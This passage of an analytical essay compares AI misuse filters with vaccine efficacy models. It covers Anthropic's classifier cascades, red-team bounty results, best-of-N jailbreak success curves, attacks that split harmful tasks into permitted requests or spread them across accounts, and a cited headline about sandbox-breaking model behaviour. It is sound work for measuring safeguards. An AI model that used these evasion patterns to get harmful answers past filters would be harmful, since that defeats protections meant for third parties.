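A flag from the probe doesn't block anything by itself, so the probe can flag generously without annoying many users. Combining the probe's and classifier's scores also caught more attacks than using either alone, probably because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. OpenAI has also used a two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while theirs looks for jailbreak attempts.

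### What the testers found

For the 2026 tests, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some versions got far more testing than others, so the team divided the count by the number of queries testers had sent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
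|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no attack that got answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the oldest system and one on the exchange classifier had done so.

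The final version has the lowest rate, but this is weak evidence of improvement because testers found only one vulnerability. If it had been no better than the oldest system, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The test conditions also differed. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades.

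A filter can have a universal jailbreak even if participants in a bounty programme don't find one. Participants found none for the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares 0.38%, the share of conversations refused by the chemical-weapons classifiers, with 0.05%, the share of queries refused by a filter for all four kinds of weapon. When Cunningham's group ran its own version of the older design on ordinary traffic, that version refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like drop is a little under a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these rates include any harmful queries in the traffic, so the share of false refusals (harmless requests blocked) may be slightly lower.

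The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the older design, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### Newer filters

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions trigger the filters on average. This is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the newer filters cover more topics.

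Anthropic then adjusted the filters several times. In July it added a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

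Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from several outside groups that attacked the cyber filters:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

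These tests used different tasks and success criteria from the bounty programme, so their results can't be added to the table above. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### Matching the terms

A filter can be described in the terms of the vaccine models as follows:

| Vaccine | Misuse filter |
|---|---|
| Host, a person who could catch the infection | A user pursuing one harmful request |
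| Exposure | One attempt to get that request answered |
| Infection | A harmful answer |
| Vaccine | The filter |
| Efficacy per exposure, e | The fraction by which the filter cuts an attempt's chance of success |
| Risk that remains at each exposure, 1 − e | The miss rate, q |
| Coverage, c | The share of misuse attempts that pass through a filtered service |
| Milder illness in vaccinated people | A less accurate or less detailed harmful answer |
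| Side effects | False refusals |

The host is a user with a particular request, so someone who pursues two different questions counts as two hosts. We need this definition because the same filter can stop one request and miss another. In the 2025 bounty programme, four reports contained an answer to the question that was hardest to get past the filter, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest one.

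### Efficacy

Efficacy is the proportion by which a filter reduces the success rate of misuse attempts. In the automated test of the chemical-weapons classifiers, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Efficacy per attempt was therefore 1 − 4.4/86, or 95%, and the miss rate was 5%.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty testers' queries. With only the model's own training to stop them, 14% succeeded. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. This final rate is about one-ninth of the earlier 4.4%, but efficacy was almost the same, at 1 − 0.5/14, or 96%. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of these queries, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get them past the filters. Without such a baseline, a low success rate could be due to weak attacks as much as to a good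 filter.

Efficacy is also an average over a particular set of attempts. The July classifier's 99% applies to one technique, and attackers can switch to another. Similarly, a vaccine tested against one strain may protect less well against others. In the September tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers caught essentially every example in a fixed set of harmful cyber requests. That is good evidence that they catch ordinary harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that they stop people who are trying to get past them.

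The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities measures how often testers found a new method that worked on most of the questions. For the final 2026 cascade, it is one in 198,000 queries. This is not a miss rate, because once someone has such a method, their next attempt may be very likely to succeed. Using one in 198,000 as q in the formulas for repeated exposure would make the filter look almost perfect.

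Refusal rates don't measure efficacy either. Most traffic is presumably harmless, so a developer who cuts blocks by 85% might let through no more misuse than before, or a good deal more. To find out, someone would have to run the old and new filters on the same harmful attempts.

Efficacy depends on the whole system as well as on the classifier, much as a good vaccine can fail if a clinic stores it badly. In the 2025 programme, a software error let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, which led to a report of what seemed to be a universal jailbreak.

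### Answers of lower quality

Some vaccinated people still get infected but fall less ill. Users who get past a filter may likewise get a worse answer, because disguising a request to get past the filter also makes the task harder for the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one method of evasion and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second method removed most of the model's ability to answer.

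The gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce answer quality less, as Cunningham's group warns. A vaccine makes illness milder by preparing the immune system, while a filter makes answers worse only by forcing users into awkward methods. If an attempt gets through without a disguise, the answer is as good as it would be without the filter.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model also limits what users get. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 does only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the filters consistently send those tasks to the older model. A blocked user still gets an answer, but only one they could have got from Opus 4.8.

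Since quality varies, a tester has to decide how good an answer must be before it counts as an infection. The 2025 results depended on this choice. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions if half detail was enough, but none did if full detail was required. The efficacy of the malaria vaccine RTS,S also depended on which outcome was counted.

### Coverage

Vaccine coverage is the share of people who are vaccinated. For a misuse filter, the useful equivalent is the share of misuse attempts made through a filtered service. The share of all users or traffic with a filter is a poor measure because most users never attempt misuse, and filtering their requests protects no one.

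Suppose a filtered service handles 95% of all AI traffic but receives only 40% of misuse attempts, because people with harmful aims often go elsewhere. If efficacy per attempt is 95%, and attempts would otherwise succeed equally often everywhere, the filter prevents 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of harmful answers. Using the share of traffic as coverage would give 90%. Attempts on models without filters count towards the total but not towards the covered share.

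The same distinction applies inside a cascade. The stronger classifier in the 2026 system checks only about 5.5% of traffic, but that share may include most misuse. In the earlier cascade, the team set the first filter to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests, while only about 10% of ordinary traffic went on to the second filter.

Some users get weaker filters by design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. If the vetting works, these organisations make few misuse attempts, so giving them Mythos hardly lowers coverage, even if they generate a lot of traffic. Coverage could fall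 a lot if the vetting fails, even if only a small share of users have Mythos.

Coverage also depends on what the developer counts as misuse. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic regards as mainly useful to defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Someone who uses the permitted search to prepare an attack hasn't beaten the filter, because the filter is meant to allow that search. Two developers with different rules could therefore report different coverage for the same users.

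### Where the comparison strains

Unlike a vaccine, which usually benefits the person who gets it, a misuse filter protects other people from the user. The user gains nothing from the filter and may try to avoid it. Vaccinated people can't easily get rid of their protection, but a blocked user can move to another service. Filter coverage can therefore fall because the filter works, which makes it less stable than vaccination coverage.

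Some harmful projects also involve no harmful attempt that a filter could catch. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, and in ten of them the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects such models could do about as well without Fable's help. In the table's terms, a working attack of this kind is an infection without an exposure, and the filter's miss rate would not reflect it.

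Exposures can also be hard to assign to hosts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body for AI developers, warns that people can spread harmful requests over several accounts. The developer would then see several users with a few attempts each instead of one user with many.

The largest difference from vaccination is that the user wants the protection to fail. Unlike a virus, a blocked user can learn from each failure and try something else. Tests on a fixed list of attempts don't measure this, so Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, finds out when the filter has blocked it, and can go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 held up about equally well against it.

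The user also chooses the number of exposures. Extra attempts can cancel out a filter's effect, as extra contacts did in Halloran's imaginary vaccine trial, and another attempt may take only a few seconds. Suppose each attempt would succeed 1% of the time without a filter, and a filter with 95% efficacy reduces this to 0.05%. If every attempt has the same independent chance, 20 attempts bring the user's overall chance of success back to about 1%.

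## What do repeated exposures reveal about the kind of protection?

Twenty attempts can undo a filter's effect only if its protection is leaky. Vaccine researchers also need to know which kind of protection a vaccine gives, and repeated exposure affects their two common measures of efficacy in opposite ways.

### Attack rates and hazard ratios

An attack rate is the share of a group that catches an infection during a study. Researchers often measure vaccine efficacy by dividing the attack rate in vaccinated people by the rate in unvaccinated people and subtracting the result from 1. They can instead subtract a hazard ratio from 1. This ratio compares the two groups' risk at one point in time, counting only people who have not yet caught the infection.

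With an all-or-nothing vaccine, the attack rate in vaccinated people is 1 − e times the rate in unvaccinated people after any number of exposures, so the measured efficacy is always e. With a leaky vaccine, both attack rates approach 100% as exposures accumulate, so their ratio approaches 1 and the measured efficacy falls towards zero.

The hazard ratio does the reverse. A leaky vaccine cuts the risk at each exposure by the fraction e, so the ratio stays at 1 − e. With an all-or-nothing vaccine, the unprotected recipients gradually catch the infection and leave the comparison, and a growing share of those who remain are immune. If p is again the risk per exposure without a vaccine, the hazard ratio at the nth exposure is:

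(1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

This starts at 1 − e and falls towards zero, so the measured efficacy rises towards 100%. Smith, Rodrigues and Fine described both drifts in the 1984 paper that introduced the two models.

Middleton and colleagues work out the attack-rate figures for a vaccine with 70% efficacy per exposure and a 10% risk of infection at each exposure. Adding the hazard ratio, and carrying the calculation on to 50 exposures, gives these measured efficacies:

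| Exposures | Attack rates, leaky | Attack rates, all-or-nothing | Hazard ratio, leaky | Hazard ratio, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| 20 | 48% | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 50 | 21% | 70% | 70% | 99.8% |

The fall in the first column looks like a vaccine wearing off. A hazard ratio can help tell the two apart because it stays level for a leaky vaccine that keeps its strength and worsens for one that is waning. However, a level hazard ratio does not prove that protection is leaky, because waning can cancel out the upward drift in an all-or-nothing vaccine's estimated efficacy.

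Attack rates are much easier to collect than hazard ratios because researchers only have to count the cases at the end. A hazard ratio requires the date of each infection or a record of who infected whom, so most trials report attack rates. Challenge studies avoid the problem by deliberately exposing each volunteer once, since both measures are correct after a single exposure. These studies are expensive to run at scale.

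If protection varies from person to person, the attack-rate figure still falls, though more slowly than for a leaky vaccine. The hazard ratio can also be wrong in this case, by an amount that depends on how protection is distributed. Middleton's group still prefers the hazard ratio as an estimate of average protection.

### What happens when a model uses the wrong figure

Modellers often use an efficacy figure from a trial as e in a leaky model. If the figure came from attack rates, they count repeated exposure twice. Repeated exposure already lowered the measured efficacy during the trial, and it lowers the vaccine's effect again in the simulated epidemic.

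Middleton and colleagues give an example with an R0 of 2.6, coverage of 60% and a measured efficacy of 30%. A leaky model with e set to 30% predicts that 82% of the population will be infected. But a trial run inside that simulated epidemic would find an efficacy of only 12% based on attack rates, which is inconsistent with the measured 30% used to set e.

To correct this, the team uses a method from Shim and Galvani that tries different values of e until the simulated attack rates give the measured efficacy of 30%. This happens when e is 51%. With this value, 83% of unvaccinated people and 58% of vaccinated people catch the infection, and the total share infected falls from 82% to 68%. Correcting e also lowers herd immunity thresholds, from 124% to below 100% for the whooping cough values mentioned earlier.

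The correction works only if the modeller knows what kind of protection the vaccine gives. In another of the team's examples, a measured efficacy of 30% corresponds to an average efficacy per exposure of 48% if the vaccine is leaky, 30% if it is all-or-nothing, and 46% for one distribution between those extremes. Treating an all-or-nothing vaccine as leaky would therefore overstate its average efficacy per exposure by 18 percentage points.

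In tests on simulated data, when the model had the same coverage and R0 as the original study, the correction recovered the true effect exactly. When they differed, the corrected forecast was usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, but it could be worse if coverage had been high in the study and the modeller assumed it was low. Leaving the figure uncorrected caused the largest errors when few people in the study population had been vaccinated, as in a clinical trial, because the infection then circulates widely and people are exposed to it more often.

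### Light and heavy exposure in prison

Researchers can also learn about a vaccine by comparing its effect in people with light and heavy exposure. This is difficult outside a laboratory because most exposures go unrecorded, but prison records show who shares a cell with whom. Lind, Dorion and colleagues (2023) used Connecticut prison records for June 2021 to May 2022 in *Evidence of leaky protection following COVID-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 infection*.

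The team compared residents whose cellmate had just tested positive, residents with a new case in their cellblock but not their cell, and residents with no documented exposure. Residents met others from their cellblock at meals and recreation but mostly stayed apart from other cellblocks. The team matched the groups by prison and date so that they faced the same local outbreak, then checked who tested positive in the next 14 days. Anyone who had received at least one dose counted as vaccinated.

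While the Omicron variant was dominant, people with some immunity had these hazard ratios compared with similarly exposed people without it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Exposure | Events | Vaccination | Past infection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None documented | 13,464 | 0.57 (0.42–0.78) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In the cellblock | 5,980 | 0.69 (0.58–0.83) | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| In the cell | 702 | 0.96 (0.64–1.46) | 0.89 | 0.80 |

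Vaccination therefore cut the hazard by 43% in people with no documented exposure but by only 4% in people with an infected cellmate. The 4% figure is imprecise, with an interval from a 36% cut to a 46% increase, but a gap this large between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.041, not adjusted for the number of comparisons). The pattern was similar when the Delta variant was dominant, with cuts of 68% in people with no documented exposure and 26% in people with an infected cellmate.

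Lind and colleagues call this protection "leaky", meaning that it depends on exposure. Under the stricter definition used here, the hazard ratio should be the same in all three groups. Time in a cell with an infected person could count as many exposures in quick succession, which would push the ratio towards 1, but probably not far enough to explain the differences between groups. Only about 16% of residents with an infected cellmate tested positive, so if all those residents had been equally exposed, a vaccine with a hazard ratio of 0.57 would have shown a ratio of only about 0.60.

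The data would fit a vaccine that protects less as the dose of virus grows. They would also fit very uneven exposure, in which a few cellmates received so much virus that almost nothing could have protected them. Purely all-or-nothing protection fits badly, because the vaccinated people it made immune should have stayed immune in a cell too.

Confounding could explain part of the trend. Vaccination was not randomized, and the team had no data on residents' other illnesses, mask-wearing, or infections before prison, or on infections among staff. People with an infected cellmate also got tested more often. Mild infections are easier to miss in people with no known exposure, and vaccinated people tend to have milder infections, so the vaccine may have looked more effective in that group than it was. When the team counted only residents who got tested, the Omicron ratios for vaccination were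 0.49 with no documented exposure and 0.81 with an infected cellmate, so the trend weakened but did not disappear.

### One miss rate, three outcomes

Filter testers can try the same request thousands of times and record every result, which vaccine researchers can rarely do with exposures to a disease. Suppose every harmful request would succeed without a filter, and the filter misses 1% of first attempts. If protection is all-or-nothing, the filter always misses the same 1% of requests, whereas if it is leaky, every attempt at any request has a 1% chance of getting through.

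Between these extremes, each request can have its own miss rate. A beta distribution, used earlier for differences in efficacy between people, can also describe this variation. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the mean miss rate is 1%, but about two-thirds of requests have a miss rate below 0.1% and about 2% have one above 10%.

As an illustration, these are the success rates after n attempts, meaning the share of harmful requests answered at least once:

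| Attempts per request | All-or-nothing | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the worst filter has let through more than sixty times as many requests as the best. The leaky filter has let through half of all requests after 69 attempts, while the mixed filter reaches that point after about 9,700.

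The filters also differ in their hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds among requests that have not yet been answered. For the leaky filter, it is always 1%. For the all-or-nothing filter, it drops to zero after the first attempt, because any request that could succeed already has. For the mixed filter, it falls gradually, from 1% on the first attempt to 0.09% on the hundredth, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones. The filter itself doesn't change. An all-or-nothing vaccine likewise seems to get better as its unprotected recipients catch the disease.

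### Where the power law comes from

If a request has miss rate q, all n attempts at it fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the share of requests still unanswered, we average this over the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(α − 1)(1 − q)^(β − 1). Multiplying by (1 − q)ⁿ only changes the second exponent, so the average has an exact form:

share unanswered = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + n)/Γ(α + β + n)]

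Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When n is large, the second bracket is close to n^(−α), which gives:

share unanswered ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unanswered share by 10^(−α). In the illustration, α is 0.1 and the formula is about 1.25 × n^(−0.1), so ten times as many attempts leave 79% as many requests unanswered. With a leaky filter, the share shrinks far faster, because every single attempt multiplies it by a constant factor.

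The exponent depends only on α because the long-run results depend on the hardest requests. After n attempts, most of the requests still unanswered have miss rates below roughly 1/n. Under a beta distribution, the share of requests with miss rates that low is proportional to (1/n)^α. A small α therefore means that many requests are almost always blocked, and that success rises slowly after the first few attempts.

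### Fitting the mixture to real attempts

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted this distribution to attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N sampling means making many varied attempts at a request and counting it as answered if any attempt succeeds. Neither model had a separate filter, so each was protected only by its training to refuse.

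The team tested 159 harmful requests on two models, with three automated ways of varying the requests and two automated judges that decided whether an answer was harmful, making 12 combinations. For each combination, the team made 10,000 attempts at every request, so it knew the true success rate after 1,000 attempts. It then tried to predict that rate from a random sample of 100 attempts per request.

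The prediction is the share of requests still unanswered after 100 attempts, multiplied by (100/1,000)^α, where α is estimated from how often each request succeeded. Its average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request will keep succeeding at the rate seen in the sample, was off by 12.04 points.

The simpler method does badly because it assigns a miss rate of zero to any request that failed in all 100 attempts. In one combination, the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was 93%. The beta method predicted 89%, while the simpler method predicted 77%, which is in effect the share of requests that succeeded within the first 100 attempts.

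The fits also show how far the models were from both extremes. These are two of the ways of varying requests, used on GPT-4.1-mini with the same judge. The first-attempt figures are the averages of the fitted distributions:

| Source of the variations | First attempt | After 1,000, if all-or-nothing | After 1,000, measured | After 1,000, if leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained to attack | 27% | 27% | 75% | nearly 100% |
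| Random changes to the text | 15% | 15% | 93% | nearly 100% |

The trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted α was 0.16 for the trained attacker and 0.37 for random changes, so random changes left fewer requests that were almost impossible to get through. A developer who ranked the two threats by a single attempt would have ranked them in the wrong order for users willing to try 15 times.

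Across all 12 combinations, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. With an α of 0.15, making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unanswered requests to about 71% of its earlier level. With an α of 1.44, it cuts the number to about 4%. Feng and colleagues note that these values describe a particular set of requests, method, model and judge, so α is not a fixed property of the model.

The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. In one combination, 95% of requests had succeeded after 484 attempts, and the team's estimate from 200 attempts was 466. In two others, the estimates were 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

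Testers with a limited number of attempts do better to spread them over many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With 1,000 attempts at each of ten requests, testers would measure those ten precisely but learn little about how requests differ.

### Does the beta distribution hold up?

Feng and colleagues found the beta distribution statistically compatible with the data in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the mismatch was slight or came from having more requests that almost always or almost never succeeded than the distribution predicts.

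The basic formula doesn't allow for requests that can never succeed, because under a beta distribution every request succeeds eventually. Feng's team offers a version in which a share π of requests is impossible and the rest follow the beta distribution. The share of requests that succeed then levels off at 1 − π. In vaccine terms, some recipients are immune and the others have partial protection of varying strength. However, an impossible request is hard to tell from a very difficult one. After 10,000 failures in a row, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

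Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested two small open models with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve, predicted the results better than a beta distribution. Biroli fitted both to the first 100 attempts and used them to predict the share of requests still unanswered later. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta predictions were off by about 1.7 for one model and almost 2 for the other.

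A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely low success rates than a beta distribution, so the unanswered share eventually falls faster than any power law. With a beta distribution, the exponent of the curve rises at first and then settles at α. Biroli's measured exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred and showed no sign of settling. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' remark that their method tended to predict too little success. A developer who uses the beta distribution to extrapolate far may therefore underestimate the risk.

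For one of the two models, the predictions were about equally accurate up to 300 attempts. The choice between the predictions matters less for a user who tries 50 times than for someone whose automated system tries 10,000 times.

Biroli also disputes a report by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan that the power law gives way to exponential decline after enough attempts. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once it is the only request likely to remain unanswered, the curve depends on that request alone, and a single request with a fixed miss rate behaves like a leaky filter. When Biroli repeated the analysis with larger sets of requests, the exponential decline began later, as this explanation predicts.

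This evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Most of the experiments varied requests by adding noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a user of an ordinary online service cannot do. A smaller test that changed the text itself gave broadly similar results.

### When attempts are not independent

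All these formulas assume that attempts at the same request are independent. Feng and colleagues draw a new variation of the request, a new answer and a new verdict for each attempt. Biroli separated the effect of the variation from that of the answer and found that some variations of a request succeed much more often than others, so attempts that reuse a variation share its success rate.

Suppose that one in ten variations of a request succeeds 10% of the time and the others never do, so the average success rate is 1%. A user who tries 100 different variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A user who picks one variation at random and sends it 100 times has only a 10% chance, because 90% of variations never work. The filter would look leaky in the first test and almost all-or-nothing in the second. Anyone reporting "100 attempts" therefore needs to specify how many of them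 were really different.

The kind of protection also depends on what the filter checks. A classifier that checks only the request normally gives the same text the same score, so a blocked request repeated word for word will normally be blocked again. A classifier that checks the answer may give a different result each time, because the model usually writes a different answer. Rewording the request gives both classifiers new text to score. The same pair of filters can therefore be close to all-or-nothing against exact repeats but much leakier against reworded requests.

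Human attackers' attempts depart from independence in another way. The automated methods in these two papers ignore previous attempts, and Biroli excludes methods that build on earlier results, but a person who learns from failures may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 cascade, for example, took 30 hours to find but then worked on most of the target questions. No fixed miss rate per request can describe a long run of failures followed by many successes. A beta distribution fitted only to the early failures would have predicted that success would become ever rarer.

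### Errors by the judge

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a filter never lets a harmful answer through, but the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful. After 1,000 attempts per request, 63% of requests would appear to have succeeded at least once, so the filter would look leaky.

Real judges make far more mistakes than that. Biroli had people check 500 answers without showing them the judges' verdicts, and they agreed with only 14% of one judge's harmful verdicts and 79% of the other's. The log-normal distribution still predicted better than the beta distribution with either judge, but the success rates depended heavily on which judge was used. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates based on one verdict were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those that required ten harmful verdicts in a row, mainly because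 the judges were inconsistent.

### What a filter test needs to report

Feng's and Biroli's results rule out both purely leaky and purely all-or-nothing protection for the models they tested. The evidence about separate filters is less direct, but it also suggests that protection is uneven. Testers in Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme got answers to some questions far more often than to others. A purely leaky filter would not produce that pattern unless the questions differed for some other reason, such as how often testers tried them. A purely all-or-nothing filter is also unlikely, because the guarded model's answers vary and users can reword their requests.

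Reports of success rates should state the number of attempts, because mistaking a rate over many attempts for a rate per attempt repeats the modellers' error with attack rates. Suppose a report says that 20% of harmful requests succeeded within ten attempts. Someone who takes 20% as the miss rate per attempt and applies the leaky formula will predict that 89% succeed within ten attempts, which contradicts the report. If the filter were leaky, the miss rate per attempt would be 2.2%.

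Testers could instead publish the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the number of requests and the number of different variations. The rate after one attempt is not enough to predict the rate after many. In Anthropic's automated test of its chemical-weapons classifiers, the success rate was 4.4%. A user who makes 100 attempts at one request could therefore have anything from a 4.4% chance of getting an answer, if protection is all-or-nothing, to a 99% chance, if it is leaky. The range is much narrower for a user who can make only a few attempts before the developer bans them.

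## What changes when a blocked attempt leads to a ban?

The leaky formulas treat exposures as independent, so someone who has resisted nine is as vulnerable to the tenth as to the first. This assumption is easy to overlook because the equations have no term for a resisted exposure. In reality, one attempt can affect the next, since fighting off a virus may strengthen a person's immunity, and a developer may close a user's account after blocking a request.

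### Immune boosting

Park, Li and colleagues (2023) added such a response, called immune boosting, to the leaky model in *Immune boosting bridges leaky and polarized vaccination models*. In their version, a vaccinated person who resists an exposure becomes fully immune without falling ill or infecting anyone. The resulting epidemic is identical to the one under an all-or-nothing vaccine ("polarized" in the paper) with the same efficacy.

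The compartment equations show why. Let λ be the hazard for an unvaccinated person, and V the share of the population that is vaccinated but can still catch the infection.

1. Vaccinated people in V meet the infection at the rate λV. A fraction 1 − e of these exposures infect them, and they resist the other e.
2. In the leaky model, only infection removes people from V, so dV/dt = −(1 − e)λV.
3. With boosting, resisted exposures also remove people, at the rate eλV. The two rates add up to λV, so dV/dt = −λV.
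4. V follows the same equation under an all-or-nothing vaccine, but it starts at (1 − e)c instead of c. Because V shrinks at the same rate per person in both models, it stays 1/(1 − e) times as large with boosting.
5. New infections in vaccinated people occur at the rate (1 − e)λV with boosting and λV with the all-or-nothing vaccine. The larger V and the factor 1 − e cancel out, so the number of new infections is the same. That keeps λ the same too, and the epidemics never diverge.

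The two vaccines differ only in when the draw takes place. It happens at vaccination with an all-or-nothing vaccine, but with boosting it happens at the first exposure, which leaves a person either infected or immune.

Park and colleagues simulated the same case as Lee's group, with an R0 of 2.5, 50% coverage and 60% efficacy. Full boosting therefore lowers the leaky vaccine's final size from 63% to 50%, the same as with the all-or-nothing vaccine. Blood tests could still distinguish the two, because after the epidemic 86% of people would have antibodies with boosting and 80% with the all-or-nothing vaccine. This assumes that people whom the all-or-nothing vaccine fails to protect have no antibodies until they are infected.

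Boosting may also follow only some resisted exposures. Gavish, Katriel and Rom-Ramon (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Immune Boosting on Population-Level Vaccine Effectiveness*, derive the share of vaccinated people who catch the infection if exposures never stop. If a fraction b of resisted exposures boost immunity, and every exposure is strong enough to infect an unvaccinated person, this share is:

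(1 − e)/[(1 − e) + eb]

Under repeated exposure, 20% of people given a vaccine with 80% efficacy are eventually infected if every resisted exposure boosts them to full immunity, 71% if one in ten does, and 100% if none do. Boosting makes epidemics smaller but doesn't change the herd immunity threshold, because the people the first case meets haven't yet resisted any exposures.

Gavish's group also models weak exposures, which carry too little virus to infect anyone but can still boost immunity. If these are common enough, vaccinated people gain protection faster than unvaccinated people catch the infection, and the efficacy measured over the whole epidemic rises above e. Vaccinating more people then lowers the measured efficacy, even though total infections fall, because less virus circulates and vaccinated people get fewer boosts.

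How much boosting happens in real diseases is uncertain. Gavish and colleagues cite one explanation for the return of whooping cough in Massachusetts in the 1980s, which is that vaccination had made the disease too rare to keep boosting people's immunity. That competes with the honeymoon explanation. Shingles provides some evidence against strong boosting. It occurs when the chickenpox virus reactivates in people who have had chickenpox, and contact with infected children might help prevent it. *Modelling Impact of Different Varicella Immunisation Strategies*, a Swedish study, assumes that each contact prevents shingles for four years. However, it notes that countries which began vaccinating against chickenpox 20 to 30 years ago have not seen the rise in shingles that this assumption would predict.

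Park's result also requires immunity to be permanent. If it fades, people who became immune at vaccination lose protection earlier than people who became immune at a later exposure, and the two epidemics can differ. *Leaky or polarised immunity* (Reyné, Kamiya and colleagues, 2025) models immunity that fades with time since infection or vaccination, but without boosting. The researchers proved that people are reinfected sooner when fading immunity is leaky than when it is all-or-nothing. They then fitted both versions to French hospital admissions during the Omicron waves. The leaky version had about 4 million more reinfections over 14 months, but it also had a lower risk of hospitalisation per infection. Both versions therefore matched the admissions, and the researchers could not tell from hospital data alone which was right.

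### The chance of success before a ban

A ban does for a filter what boosting does for a vaccine. Let q be the miss rate per attempt and r the probability that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. Suppose that every harmful request would succeed without the filter, and that the user keeps trying until they get an answer or lose the account. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- the filter misses it, with probability q
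- the filter blocks it and the developer bans the user, with probability (1 − q)r
- the filter blocks it and the user can try again, with probability (1 − q)(1 − r)

The third outcome puts the user back where they started, so the chance of ever succeeding depends only on the other two:

q/[q + (1 − q)r]

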